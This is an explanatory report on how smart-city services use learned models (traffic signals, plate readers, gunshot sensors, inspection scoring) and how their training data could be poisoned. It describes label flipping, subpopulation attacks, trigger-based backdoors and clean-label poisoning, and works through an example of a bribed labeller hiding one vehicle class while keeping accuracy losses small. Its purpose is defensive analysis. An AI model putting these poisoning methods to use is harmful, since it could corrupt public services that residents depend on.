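# Machine learning in smart cities and the security of its training data

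## Smart cities, learned models and data poisoning: the basic ideas

A smart city collects data about its streets, utilities and residents and uses it to run services. Cameras and road sensors help time traffic signals, meters help plan electricity and water supply, and residents' phones and complaints help the city decide where to send repair crews. Some of these services follow rules that engineers wrote by hand, while others use machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples. Someone who can alter those examples may be able to alter the service, and doing so deliberately is called data poisoning.

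The term "smart city" has no agreed definition. *Cybersecurity Best Practices for Smart Cities* (2023), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and six other security agencies from five countries in all, defines smart cities by function, as communities that connect the equipment controlling physical infrastructure to networks and software that collect and analyse data. A university campus or a military base can qualify, and such a place might automate its wastewater treatment or traffic management. *Draft international guidelines on people-centred smart cities* (2025), from the United Nations human settlements programme, UN-Habitat, starts with goals. It says that technology should improve residents' quality of life, that residents should take part in developing it, and that digital tools alone do not make a city smart. Goals are a reasonable basis for judging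 a city's plans, but the functional definition is more useful for security because it identifies the devices, data and connections that an attacker could reach.

### Fixed rules and learned models

Many traffic signals use a loop detector, a coil of wire under the road that detects the metal of vehicles above it. A simple signal controller might keep the light green while the loop detects cars, up to a limit of 40 seconds. An engineer chose that limit and can read, test and change the rule. Past traffic doesn't affect the rule. If someone tampers with the loop, the light stays green too long, but the problem ends when a technician repairs the loop.

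A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to example data, without anyone writing that behaviour out as rules. At the same junction, a learned model could forecast the queue on each approach, and the controller could give more green time to the longest one. A very simple forecast might look like this:

queue in ten minutes = a + b × (queue now) + c × (cars passing the previous junction)

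A fitting program chooses a, b and c by comparing the formula's forecasts with months of traffic records and keeping the values that give the smallest error. Larger models are fitted in the same way but have thousands or millions of such numbers. With that many numbers, a model can pick up patterns that no engineer thought of, but an engineer cannot find a bad number just by reading through them all.

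If the past records are false, the values of a, b and c will be wrong, and so will the forecasts, even when every sensor on the street is working. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with five partner bodies, also concludes that an attacker who can manipulate the data can manipulate a model's decision logic, because the model takes that logic from the data.

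### A small example: counting trucks

Suppose a city decides to use a model to count the trucks on a residential street from camera images. The training pipeline is the series of steps in which people or machines collect raw data, clean it, label it, store it and use it to fit the model.

Roadside cameras take 10,000 usable pictures of single vehicles. Workers at an outside company then label each picture "truck" or "other". The label is the recorded answer that the model should learn to give. The engineers put 8,000 labelled pictures into the training set and hold back the remaining 2,000.

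During training, the program produces an answer for each picture, compares it with the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the total error, or "loss". This is called supervised learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to attack terminology, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes classification, where the answer is a category such as "truck", from regression, where it is a quantity such as the length of a queue.

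The engineers then validate the model by running it on the 2,000 pictures it has not seen. If it gets 1,900 of them right, its accuracy is 95%. The two sets of pictures must not overlap, since otherwise a model could score very well by memorising its training pictures. Validation can still miss labelling errors, because the same workers labelled both sets. If their labels are wrong in the same way throughout, the test measures agreement with the wrong answers.

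Deployment means putting the model to work, here by connecting it to the live cameras. New pictures arrive without labels, and nobody checks most of the answers. After a year or so the model may start to miss trucks, perhaps because delivery firms have bought vehicles of an unfamiliar shape. The engineers then collect and label newer pictures and fit the model again, which is called retraining. Retraining keeps the model accurate, but it also gives outsiders another chance to get something into the training set. For this reason the NSA advises operators to repeat verification and validation every time new data or user feedback enters a model.

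Vassilev and colleagues list three documented incidents of data poisoning outside cities: users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and someone submitted altered samples of a ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify that family. All three systems were updating continuously from material that strangers supplied. Vassilev and colleagues also caution that poisoning is difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over the training process.

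How much control outsiders have over the data depends on where it comes from. Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, gave smart cities as their example of systems that rely heavily on public data, gathered by sensors that include people's smartphones. They expected an attack on such a system to be devastating because of this reliance, but cited no incident.

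Crowdsourced data is data that many members of the public contribute, knowingly or through their devices, as when residents send the city photographs of passing trucks. A Sybil device is a fake device or account, one of many that a single attacker runs to look like many contributors. For example, one person with 500 fake accounts could outnumber the real residents of the street.

Some projects use federated learning, in which devices or organisations train a model on their own data and send only model updates (proposed changes to the model's internal numbers) to a server that combines them. Ten neighbouring cities could build a shared truck counter this way without exchanging pictures. Provenance is a verifiable record of where data came from and who has changed it. For a truck picture, it would identify the camera, the time, the worker who chose the label and anyone who later edited the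 picture or the label.

### Data poisoning and its aims

Data poisoning is deliberately adding, altering or relabelling training data so that the fitted model behaves as an attacker wants. In its simplest form, label flipping, the attacker changes the recorded answer but not the example, so that a picture of a truck is labelled "other". Decision-time false data, by contrast, reaches a system while it is operating and misleads it without changing the model, as when a driver disguises one truck on one morning.

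Two percentages describe how large a poisoning attack is and how well it works. The poisoning rate is the share of training records the attacker altered or added. The attack success rate is the share of targeted test cases on which the poisoned model gives the answer the attacker wants.

Some attackers want the model to perform badly overall. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning, because a model that is wrong often enough is in effect unavailable. In the truck example, an attacker could flip labels at random across the training set. This takes little skill but may require many flipped labels, and the damage usually shows up as lower accuracy in ordinary tests. Ramirez and colleagues report that researchers usually limit the attacker to less than 30% of the data, which in a set of 8,000 pictures would still allow almost 2,400 false ones.

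An attacker can also aim for errors on just one class or place. Suppose a fuel company wants its tankers left out of the count, and tankers appear in 2% of the pictures, 160 in the training set and 40 in the validation set. The company bribes a worker to label all 160 training pictures "other", so the poisoning rate is 2%. If the fitted model then classifies 36 of the 40 validation tankers as "other", the attack success rate is 90%. Those 36 errors can lower overall accuracy by at most 1.8 percentage points, from 95% to 93.2%, which an engineer could easily attribute to chance. If the worker had mislabelled the validation pictures too, the measured accuracy might not fall at all.

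The same method can target a place as well as a type of vehicle, provided the pictures contain some clue to where they were taken. Vassilev and colleagues describe such attacks on a "subpopulation", a group of records that share certain features. The attacker needs little knowledge of the model, and the number of poisoned records required grows with the size of the group, not the whole dataset. An attack on a small district or a rare vehicle therefore requires relatively few poisoned records.

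A third possible aim is a backdoor, a fault learned in training that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker. The attacker might add pictures of trucks with a yellow square on the rear door, all labelled "other", to the training data. The model learns to associate the square with that label. It still counts ordinary trucks correctly, but it doesn't count a truck whose driver has stuck a yellow square on the rear door. Validation doesn't reveal the fault, because none of the held-back pictures contains the square.

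Gu and colleagues introduced this technique in 2017 under the name BadNets, using a small patch on training images, and later researchers planted backdoors in face recognition systems with sunglasses and earrings as the trigger. Physical triggers matter for cities because their cameras record objects that anyone can paint or put a sticker on. A backdoor requires more from the attacker than other forms of poisoning because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, the attacker has to influence both the training data and, later, the input to the working model.

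### What an attacker may know and may change

Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including the training data and the model's design and settings. A dishonest engineer at the company that built the truck counter might come close to this. Researchers make this strong assumption mainly to find out how bad the worst case could be. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the system and can at most send it inputs and watch the outputs. Even then, the attacker can build a substitute model that behaves similarly and use it to work out which false records are likely to do damage, according to *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025).

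Gray-box attacks fall in between, but papers define them differently. Zhao and colleagues describe a gray-box attacker as having partial knowledge, such as the model's design or some of its training data. Ramirez and colleagues use the term for a far more dangerous attacker, who may know the model and all its training data but not the defence that protects it. Anyone comparing two published gray-box results should first check what the attacker was assumed to know in each experiment.

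Knowledge is of little use to an attacker who cannot change the training data. Some attackers may be able to add or alter records, as a resident who uploads photographs can. A labelling worker may control the labels but not the pictures. An uploader may control the pictures while honest workers choose the labels, and researchers call an attack under this restriction clean-label poisoning. It usually needs more poisoned records than an attack with false labels, but checking the labels will not expose it, because they are correct.

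Sometimes the attacker can get the victim to supply the wrong label. Ramirez and colleagues describe an attack on email filters in which the attacker sends ordinary-looking messages from a blacklisted address. The filter marks them as spam because of the address and later trains on them, so it starts to treat everyday words as signs of spam.

In federated learning, a participant can also send the server a false model update without altering any data. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning and treat it separately from data poisoning, though its aims are the same. They note that degrading a shared model as a whole usually requires control of a large percentage of the participants, which is one reason an attacker might want Sybil devices. The supplier of a model is in an even stronger position and could tamper with the training program itself. According to CISA, communities building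 smart infrastructure often rely on vendors to procure and integrate the hardware and software, so the people able to do this may not work for the city.

### Problems that resemble poisoning

Several other problems affect the same data. Data theft gives someone records they should not have, but it leaves the training set, and therefore the model, unchanged. A sensor fault puts false records into the training set by accident, as when a dirty lens makes every vehicle look like a dark block. Data drift is gradual change in the world that makes a model less accurate because true records from the past no longer resemble the present. Unrepresentative data contains true records but omits some of the conditions in which the model will be used, as when a training set has no pictures taken at night.

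A city that notices its truck counts going wrong may not know which of these is the cause. The NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual decline suggests drift, while an abrupt, dramatic change makes a deliberate attack more likely. The rule helps to catch an attacker who wants to wreck the model quickly. It would be much less help against the fuel company, whose tankers never appeared in the count, or against a backdoor that nobody has used yet.

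## Which city services depend on learned models

False training data does harm only when a person or machine acts on what a model learned from it. A city service depends on a learned model if a wrong output would change what the service does and no person or fixed rule would stop the error first.

This test traces a wrong output from the model to its effect on the street. For example, a model that watches road cameras for floods might report water on a dry road. If that report lowers a barrier automatically, the service depends on the model. If a clerk looks at the picture before closing the road, the clerk can catch the false alarm. The clerk is much less help when the model misses a flood, because nobody sends the clerk pictures of roads that the model has marked as dry. Many city services have a check like this, which catches false alarms but not misses.

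The New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 tools that 19 agencies reported for 2025, up from 55 the year before. Agencies also rated how independently each tool acts. An "informative" tool gives advice that staff can ignore, and a "supervised" tool needs an employee's permission to act. A "monitored" tool acts unless an employee overrides it, and a "fully autonomous" tool acts with no employee involved.

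These ratings are useful, but they don't measure how much a service depends on a model. The city's flood-detection tool is rated "fully autonomous", yet its output is only one of several pieces of evidence staff use to identify flooding hot spots. The fire department schedules building inspections according to the scores from its risk model, which is rated only "informative".

The list also relies on agencies to report their own tools. In October 2024 the technology office could not independently verify all of their submissions, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024), and City & State (2026) reported on a state audit that also raised the issue of self-reporting. The city may therefore be using tools that are not on the list.

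### Traffic prediction and signals

San José uses a learned model to give buses green lights. The city's *AI Reviews & Inventory* describes the system, LYT.transit, in a review from about 2023. The system receives each bus's position, speed, route and punctuality. A regression model uses these to estimate arrival times, in seconds, at the junctions ahead, and the vendor's software sends each signal controller a priority request when the bus is due. The city had the system working at 121 of the 122 junctions on two routes. No employee approves the individual requests, so the service depends on its model.

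The vendor, LYT, retrains the model every week on new trips by the same buses, after removing outlier trips. If the predictions are wrong, buses wait at red lights or drivers on side streets wait for a bus that isn't there. City staff can switch the system off, and the signals then work as they did before. But staff may not know when to do so because, according to the city's own assessment, operators would notice a fault only from its effects, such as buses waiting a long time at a junction.

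Midtown in Motion, which adjusts traffic signals in central Manhattan between 34th and 57th Streets, may not use machine learning. Radio sensors measure how long vehicles take to travel between points. The software sorts congestion into four levels, from light to heavy, and uses the level to choose a signal plan, which takes effect unless an employee overrides it. The city's inventory lists the system's training data as "N/A". On this description, there is no training set to poison, though false data, such as a false travel time, could still mislead the system when it chooses a plan.

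Adaptive traffic signals are also less common than their publicity might suggest. In Alexandria, Virginia, most signals still follow time-of-day schedules, according to the city's page *Adaptive Signal Control*, updated in November 2026. From spring 2027, cameras will let signals on the main corridors respond to waiting vehicles. The city mentions artificial intelligence and short-term traffic prediction only as possibilities for the second phase. Even a signal that follows a fixed rule can depend on machine learning, though, because the camera that counts cars for it may well use a learned model.

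Several North American traffic projects are still small or simulated. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) reports about 30% less time in traffic at one intersection. In Colorado Springs, engineers tested a system that combines radar, laser sensors and video at two intersections before a planned expansion to 48, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2025). In a simulation of Toronto's Sheppard Avenue, reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, cut total travel time by up to 19%, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026).

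In Beijing's Tongzhou District, a traffic signal system uses cameras and detectors to control single junctions in quiet periods, create "green waves" along roads as traffic builds, and coordinate whole areas at peak hours. *Beijing’s autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People’s Republic of)*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, gives a 32.5% fall in average travel time on major roads after deployment. Much of that gain could come from coordinating signals that previously ran on isolated fixed timings, so the figure doesn't show how much the district depends on learned predictions. Google's Green Light only recommends timing changes, and city engineers decide whether to make them.

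A bad signal plan mostly causes delays. Signal cabinets in the United States normally contain a conflict monitor, a separate device that switches the lights to flashing if two conflicting directions get a green light at the same time. The monitor follows a fixed rule and doesn't use the traffic model, so a bad forecast alone should not send crossing cars into the intersection together.

Travel-time predictions can matter more when they are used to dispatch ambulances. New York's fire department uses past ambulance trips to calibrate a model of travel times across the city. A vendor uses this model to produce an ordered list of areas where the dispatch system should look for an available ambulance. Since September 2025, the model has also accepted the time of day as an input. A wrong travel time could lead the system to suggest an ambulance when another is closer, and a dispatcher in a hurry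 might have little reason to question the suggestion.

### Cameras and number-plate readers

A number-plate reader finds the plate in a picture and predicts the characters on it. Software then compares those characters with a "hot list" of stolen or wanted vehicles and alerts the police if it finds a match. This comparison follows a fixed rule and can't detect a misread plate. An officer has to catch the error by looking at the picture, or at the car itself, before stopping anyone.

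Flock, a large American supplier, says it has more than 120,000 cameras across the country, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). That is roughly consistent with an independent count by volunteers at DeFlock, a group that opposes the cameras. They had mapped 133,607 plate readers by August 20, 2026, about 110,000 of them Flock's, according to SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026). Their map is probably incomplete.

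Besides reading plates, the models record a vehicle's make, body type, colour and damage, according to BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates*. A detective who has no plate number can search for a vehicle by its appearance. If the model recorded the wrong colour or body type, the vehicle may not appear in the results, and the detective would have no way of knowing.

In Raleigh, North Carolina, Flock license plate cameras helped police clear 134 cases in 2025 and another 110 in the first half of 2026, according to the City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?*. The city allows only trained police employees to search the records, and they must document a reason, such as a case number. This rule limits misuse by officers but doesn't test whether the camera read the plate correctly.

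Police have stopped, detained or jailed innocent drivers after plate-reader errors in at least 27 cases since 2018, according to a tracker by the Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm. Young Americans for Liberty, which campaigns against the cameras, cites the tracker and also Flock's figure of roughly 20 billion plate scans a month. If, for illustration, one scan in 10,000 were wrong, there would be 2 million errors a month. Nearly all would be harmless because the misread plate would not match anything on a hot list. An officer would have to catch the few that did match.

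Other camera services carry lower stakes. In January 2025, New York began using roadside noise cameras with vendor software that classifies a loud sound as a muffler, a horn or something else, and tries to read the vehicle's plate. Staff review the recordings themselves before the city issues a summons, so they can catch false accusations.

San José staff use a phone app from the company Zabble to judge how full a bin is and whether it contains the wrong kind of waste. Professional annotators label pictures from Zabble's customers, and the company retrains its models twice a year when it has enough new pictures. Users can correct the app's answers. The city uses the results to decide where to send educational letters, not fines, so an error might mean a household gets a letter it doesn't need.

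### Gunshot sensors

SoundThinking's ShotSpotter uses microphones on rooftops and other high places to detect gunfire. Under a fixed rule, at least three sensors must detect and locate the same sound before the system can produce an alert, according to the company's *San Francisco’s Biannual Audit of ShotSpotter Technology*. Software then classifies the sound. In New York, acoustic experts review sounds classified as potential gunfire, and the police receive a notification if the experts confirm them.

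AP reported that the company's experts work under a commitment to classify sounds and alert police in less than a minute. The company told AP that the experts agreed with the software more than 90% of the time. That figure could mean the software is usually right, or that experts under time pressure tend to accept its answer. In either case, the experts protect mainly against false alarms, because a gunshot that the software classifies as a firework may never reach them.

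According to SoundThinking's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), ShotSpotter has more than 170 customers and covers more than 1,100 square miles. In Pittsburgh, the sensors cover just over a third of the city. Alerts appear on a map at a police monitoring centre with a recording of the sound, and the 911 dispatch centre sends officers.

The Pittsburgh City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) found that 25% of ShotSpotter alerts were unfounded, almost the same as the 24% for 911 calls about gunfire. The auditors also classed 63% of alerts from 2018 to 2023 as "productive", but they counted a clear decision that no report was needed as a productive result, so the figure isn't the share of alerts that led police to a shooting.

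Other cities have found quite different error rates. In New York, 87% of alerts were not confirmed as shootings, according to a 2024 audit covered in ASIS International's *NYPD Officers Spent Thousands of Hours Responding to Unconfirmed Gunshot Detect Alerts*, though some may have been real gunfire that left no evidence. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* also criticised the contract because its performance standard focused on missed incidents and did not measure how many alerts were confirmed as shootings.

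San José tested a rival system from Flock. At first, 50% of its 123 alerts were confirmed as gunfire. After Flock recalibrated the sensors in July 2023, the share rose to 81%, according to Northeastern University's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling*. A vendor's adjustment can greatly change how often police respond to false alarms.

Calls from residents could expose the sensors' mistakes, but often nobody calls. The City of Sacramento's *Agreement* (2025) lists 4,136 ShotSpotter activations from 2020 to 2024, of which 3,529, or 85%, came without a citizen's call. In Pittsburgh, 911 calls fell by half from their 2014 level after the city introduced the sensors, though the controller's figures don't establish why. If residents have stopped calling because they expect the sensors to alert the police, the police now depend on the sensors more than they did at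 the start. A missed shooting could then delay help for a wounded person, and a false alarm sends armed officers to a street where they expect a gunman.

### Electricity, water and air

Electricity operators need to predict how much power people will use. A demand-forecasting model typically uses past consumption, the weather forecast and the calendar to predict demand for each hour of the next day. Operators or scheduling software then arrange enough generation to meet it. If a region will need 10,000 megawatts at 6 p.m. and the forecast is 5% too low, the operator is 500 megawatts short and has to use reserve plants, which may be expensive. A blackout would require further failures, such as too little reserve. Operators can see actual demand minute by minute, which helps them correct forecasting errors.

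Models that detect electricity theft score each customer by looking for suspicious patterns in meter readings, such as a sudden permanent drop. Inspectors visit the customers with the highest scores, and their findings can become labels for the next round of training. A wrong score can send inspectors to an honest customer or let a thief avoid a visit. Utilities can also look for theft without a learned model, by comparing the power that passes through a neighbourhood transformer with the total recorded by all the meters on it. If the transformer's figure is much higher, after allowing for normal losses, some power is going unmetered, but the comparison doesn't identify the thief.

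These services are harder to quantify from city records. New York's law applies to city agencies, so the inventory would not cover a model run by Con Edison, the private company that distributes most of the city's electricity.

Water utilities can look for leaks with a fixed rule. Few people use water at 3 a.m., so a high flow into a neighbourhood at that hour suggests a leak. A learned model can estimate where the leak is from the flow, the pressure and the sound of the pipes. A repair crew normally confirms the location before digging and can catch a false alarm, but an undetected leak may continue for months.

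Intrusion detection looks for signs that someone has interfered with the system. A model learns which combinations of tank levels, pump states and network traffic are normal, and alerts an operator to unusual ones. A missed attack could be much more serious than a missed leak, although valves, pumps and chemical dosing equipment often have their own fixed safety limits.

New York's Department of Environmental Protection, which runs the city's water supply, has used a machine-learning tool to look for cyber threats since July 2025. The tool analyses computer and network logs, including staff user IDs, and produces alerts, risk scores and recommended actions. It is rated "monitored". The tool's description covers office computing and doesn't mention pumps or valves. The department withholds the vendor's name to avoid helping attackers.

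None of the five tools the department reported forecasts water demand or searches for leaks. The New York City Office of Technology & Innovation describes a model that predicts consumption for the next 24 hours from 90 days of hourly data, but only as an example to help agencies fill in the form.

The department began using FloodVision in September 2025. The model uses pictures from the transport department's road cameras to estimate whether a street is flooded and how deep the water is. Its training pictures come from the same cameras. A wrong estimate might affect which streets the city prioritizes, but staff first compare the estimates with other evidence.

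Cities can measure air quality with cheap sensors placed between a small number of accurate reference stations. Heat and humidity affect the cheap sensors, so engineers fit a model that corrects their readings to match a nearby reference station. The corrected values can appear on a public map without anyone checking them. If the map shows less pollution than there is, a person with asthma might exercise outdoors when the air is bad. In the United States, regulators use approved instruments to decide whether an area meets legal limits, so an error on the map need not affect enforcement. Neither New York's environmental department nor its health department reported such a model for 2025.

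### Policing and inspections

Predictive policing usually means forecasting where crimes will happen. *Developing Future Human-Centered Smart Cities* (Ahmad, Maabreh and colleagues, 2020) gave the example of PredPol, a product that predicted "hot spots" for patrols. The model uses past crime records to produce a list of places, and a commander decides whether to send officers there. Officers who patrol an area more heavily may record more crime in it, and those records can raise the next forecast, so an early error can reinforce itself.

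The New York Police Department reported three tools for 2025: face recognition, ShotSpotter and Patternizr. It reported no hot-spot forecasting. Patternizr compares past crimes and estimates the probability that a burglary, robbery or grand larceny belongs to a series, using features such as place, time and the suspect's description. Analysts decide whether the crimes are connected, and detectives may then investigate them together. The training examples are patterns that analysts identified by hand between 2006 and 2015, about 10,000 for each type of crime. The 2025 update was routine maintenance, with no mention of newer examples. A wrong match mostly wastes an analyst's time, but a missed match could leave two detectives working separately on crimes by the same person.

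Inspection models have more influence over what a city does each day. New York's fire department scores about 330,000 buildings with a model called ALARM. The model estimates the probability of a structural fire from past incidents, housing characteristics and complaints to 311, the city's non-emergency line. It separately estimates the risk of death or injury. The department combines the two estimates into a score from one (highest risk) to nine, which it uses to schedule inspections.

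The team retrains the model each month on five years of incidents. An inspector sent to a low-risk building by mistake will see that it is safe, but a dangerous building that received a score of nine will go unnoticed while it waits for inspection. Some of the input comes from residents' complaints, so members of the public can affect a building's score, though one complaint is unlikely to change it much.

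The city's child welfare agency also uses a model to select cases, because its quality reviewers can examine only about 3,000 of roughly 50,000 investigations a year. The ordinary investigation continues in every case, so the model affects only which cases get the extra review. Reviewers don't see the scores, which should keep a high score from influencing their judgement. In 2025 the agency retrained the model to correct for data drift, caused partly by changes in policy and practice.

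New York's health department used Yelp restaurant reviews to find outbreaks of food poisoning. A text classifier gave each review a "sick score" based on words such as "vomit" and on whether several people fell ill. Staff read the high-scoring reviews, decided whether they described food poisoning, and contacted the reviewers. These decisions also became training labels, so anyone's review could enter the training data, but only after an employee had labelled it. The department has received no data for this tool since January 31, 2025, so the service does not currently depend on the model.

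### Chat assistants and residents' requests

A chat assistant may only choose among answers that staff have already written. The assistant at New York's youth department, for example, handles an average of about 2,100 requests a day. One model estimates what the resident wants, and another searches the prepared answers and returns the best match. Employees don't check each reply. If a model makes a mistake, the resident gets an accurate answer to a question they didn't ask, which is usually more annoying than dangerous.

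An assistant that writes its own text can invent information. New York's MyCity chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer questions about permits, licences and city services without an employee's involvement. A shop owner who followed a wrong answer could break the law or miss a deadline. In 2025 the city added 311 articles to the material the chatbot drew on. This design lets staff change the answers by changing the articles, without OpenAI retraining the model. The city shut the chatbot down in February 2026.

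The city's schools use an assistant for technical support that receives about 1,500 calls and 300 web inquiries a day. It completes about 30% of the calls and 10% of the web inquiries itself and passes the rest to people. Callers can ask for a person at any time, so they can get around most errors.

Learned models also affect how residents' requests reach the city. Since December 2025, people using New York's 311 app have been able to upload a photograph of a problem and choose from a list of suggested forms. In San José, a Google model translates requests from Spanish and Vietnamese into English for call-centre staff. City staff train it further on pairs of sentences about topics such as potholes and abandoned vehicles. They found its Vietnamese-to-English translations relatively poor, though usable. A staff member who reads only English cannot easily tell when a fluent translation is wrong,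 and might send the wrong crew.

### Automation and harm compared

The table orders services from least to most human involvement, and within each group from most to least potential harm. "High" harm means one bad output could plausibly contribute to an injury or a wrongful arrest. "Medium" means substantial cost, lost protection or unfair treatment, and "low" means delay or inconvenience. These ratings are judgements about typical uses, and a large or repeated error could do more damage.

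| How the output takes effect | Service | Harm | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically, without approval of each output | Public air-quality maps | Medium | Varies by operator |
| | MyCity chatbot (closed February 2026) | Medium | OpenAI controlled the model |
| | San José bus priority | Low | Weekly |
| | New York youth department assistant | Low | Staff maintain the answers |
| | Midtown in Motion signals | Low | No training data listed |
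| Automatically or after a quick human check | Gunshot alerts | High | Vendor adds data from new deployments; schedule not stated |
| | Ambulance suggestions | High | Calibrated on past trips |
| | Electricity demand forecasts | Medium | Varies by operator |
| A person decides, but sees mainly what the model selects | Number-plate alerts | High | Not stated |
| | New York fire inspections | High | Monthly |
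| | Water intrusion alerts | High | Varies by operator |
| | Electricity theft and water leaks | Medium | Varies by operator |
| | Patternizr | Medium | Examples from 2006 to 2015 |
| A person checks the evidence directly | Noise-camera summonses | Medium | Not stated |
| | FloodVision | Low | Road-camera footage; schedule not stated |
| | San José bin inspections | Low | Twice a year |

In these examples, the services most likely to cause serious harm are usually not fully automated. A person is involved, but that person may have less than a minute to decide, or may never see the cases the model missed.

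### "AI" labels and undisclosed training data

A service can be labelled "AI" without having learned anything from data. The City of San José gives its purchasing staff a checklist for recognising AI systems, and one question is whether the vendor's marketing uses words such as "personalized" or "adaptive". This is a sensible way to choose products for closer review but a poor way to identify those with training data that someone could poison, because a traffic signal that follows a hand-written rule can also be adaptive.

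City inventories list learned models alongside tools that follow fixed rules. A New York official told the city council that many, but not all, of the listed tools come from AI, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024). Of the 17 tools that the health department reported for 2025, 11 have "N/A" under training data. Most of these 11 are laboratory programs that align or compare genetic sequences using fixed methods. The city's list also includes the schools' admissions system, which matches students to places using a published step-by-step procedure and has no training data.

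Other products clearly do learn, but the city cannot tell what data they learn from. For many of New York's purchased tools, including the noise cameras and ShotSpotter, the entry under training data is "proprietary to the vendor". That entry does not show whether the vendor trains on recordings from New York, from other cities, or neither.

Some vendors disclose whether they train on customers' data. LYT and Zabble acknowledge that they train on data from customers' deployments. Wordly, which translates San José's public meetings, states that it never uses customer data for training. Cities have begun to ask for such statements in a standard form. The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, a template for public agencies, includes questions for vendors about how they trained a system and on what data. San Francisco requires departments and vendors to answer 22 standard questions about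 AI in use, according to the city's *San Francisco AI Use Inventory (Chapter 22J)*.

A vendor may tell investors more than it tells a city. In its 2026 letter to stockholders, SoundThinking said that every additional deployment enriches the training data for its next models. A New York official could infer that recordings from customer cities help train ShotSpotter, but would still not know which recordings the company uses, who labels them or how often it retrains.

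## How data from sensors and residents becomes training data

A camera picture or a resident's complaint usually passes through several organisations before it becomes training data. People at each organisation may be able to change the record, and some also check it. In their guidance, the NSA and its partners divide the life of an AI system into six stages, from planning to monitoring, and list maliciously modified data as a risk at every stage except planning.

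### One picture's route into a model

Take one picture from the truck-counting example. It shows a delivery truck at 8:15 on a Monday morning.

The camera takes the picture and adds the time and its own identification number. At this point the record depends on the technician who aims and cleans the camera, the manufacturer that updates its software, and anyone who can reach the lens or put something in front of it. City staff typically check that a camera is online and that its pictures aren't black or frozen. These checks find broken cameras but would not reveal that someone had turned a camera slightly so that it misses one lane.

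The camera then sends the picture over a fibre or mobile network, which a contractor may run. An encrypted connection prevents the contractor or an intruder from changing the picture on the way. It can also let the city's server confirm which device sent the picture, but it can't show whether the scene in front of the camera was genuine.

On the server, software aggregates the data. It resizes the pictures, deletes duplicates and adds details such as the weather. For many other sensors, it keeps only totals, such as the number of vehicles in each five-minute period. An engineer can't tell afterwards whether a total of 60 vehicles represents 60 real ones, or 45 real ones and 15 false ones. A mistake in aggregation can also affect every record at once. The NSA gives the example of a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres. If nobody adjusted the training program, a car travelling at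 30 miles per hour would enter the data as 48. Software often checks that values fall within a plausible range, but that check would miss this error because 48 miles per hour is a plausible speed.

Next, a worker at the labelling company looks at the picture and chooses "truck". Labelling companies often show the same picture to three workers and keep the majority answer, or mix in pictures whose answers they already know. These methods catch careless workers but are weaker against two workers who agree on a false answer, and they don't help if the instructions are wrong. A manager who tells everyone to label delivery trucks as "other" can change far more labels than any one worker.

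The labelled picture may then sit in a database for years. Database administrators, engineers, staff at the cloud company and anyone with a stolen password may be able to alter it. Access lists limit who can do so, and logs may record who did. Digital signatures can expose a later change if the database's owner uses them. Without such a tool, a change could easily go unnoticed, because the picture has already passed the labelling checks and nobody has a reason to look at it again.

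Engineers usually use a program to split the pictures at random into training and validation sets. With video, a camera may have taken four pictures of the same truck within two seconds. If three go into the training set and one into the validation set, the model may recognise that truck and seem more accurate than it is. Engineers can avoid this by putting all the pictures from one camera or one day in the same set. If the data contains false records, random splitting also puts some of them into the validation set. City staff can address this by taking and labelling a few hundred test pictures themselves and storing them separately.

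An engineer then runs the training program to fit the model. Vassilev and colleagues (NIST, 2025) write that an attacker might control the program's source code, including its random number generator and third-party libraries, which are often open source. A city that pays a vendor to fit the model will probably never see this code. It may see only the model's accuracy on the validation set, which is the usual check.

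An engineer releases the model by copying a file of its learned parameters to the live system. Anyone who can replace that file can change the service without touching the training data. A careful operator runs the old and new versions on the same pictures, tries the new one at a few junctions, and keeps the old one in case the city needs it again.

Retraining repeats the process with newer records, often with less human attention. For example, LYT's weekly filter for outlier bus trips would probably catch one trip that took three times as long as usual, but it might miss 50 trips that were each 10% too slow. Old records can also stay in use for a long time. In the New York fire department's building-risk model, one false incident record could be used in about 60 monthly fittings before it drops out of the five-year window.

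### Who controls the source

The first steps in turning a record into training data depend on where the record comes from. In *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, Wang, Wang and Ban sort transport data by the part of the system that produces it: road users, infrastructure, or the communication between them. They point out that these sources are connected, so false data from vehicles can also cause errors in the infrastructure. When a city decides how far to trust a record, knowing who controlled it before the city received it is more useful than knowing which part of the system produced it.

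A city has the most control over its own sensors. In May 2026 the Contra Costa Transportation Authority in California marked the start of work on signals at about 365 intersections (Johnson and Blasky, 2026, *Traffic signals across Contra Costa County are getting smarter*). Depending on local needs, the upgrades may include video or radar detectors, cameras that engineers can view remotely, and fast links between signals. Public agencies can choose who maintains this equipment, replace faulty detectors, and check a detector's count against a camera's view. But the project spans 19 cities and towns as well as land outside them, so many employees and contractors will probably need access. The fast links that help coordinate signals could also help an intruder move from one signal to the next.

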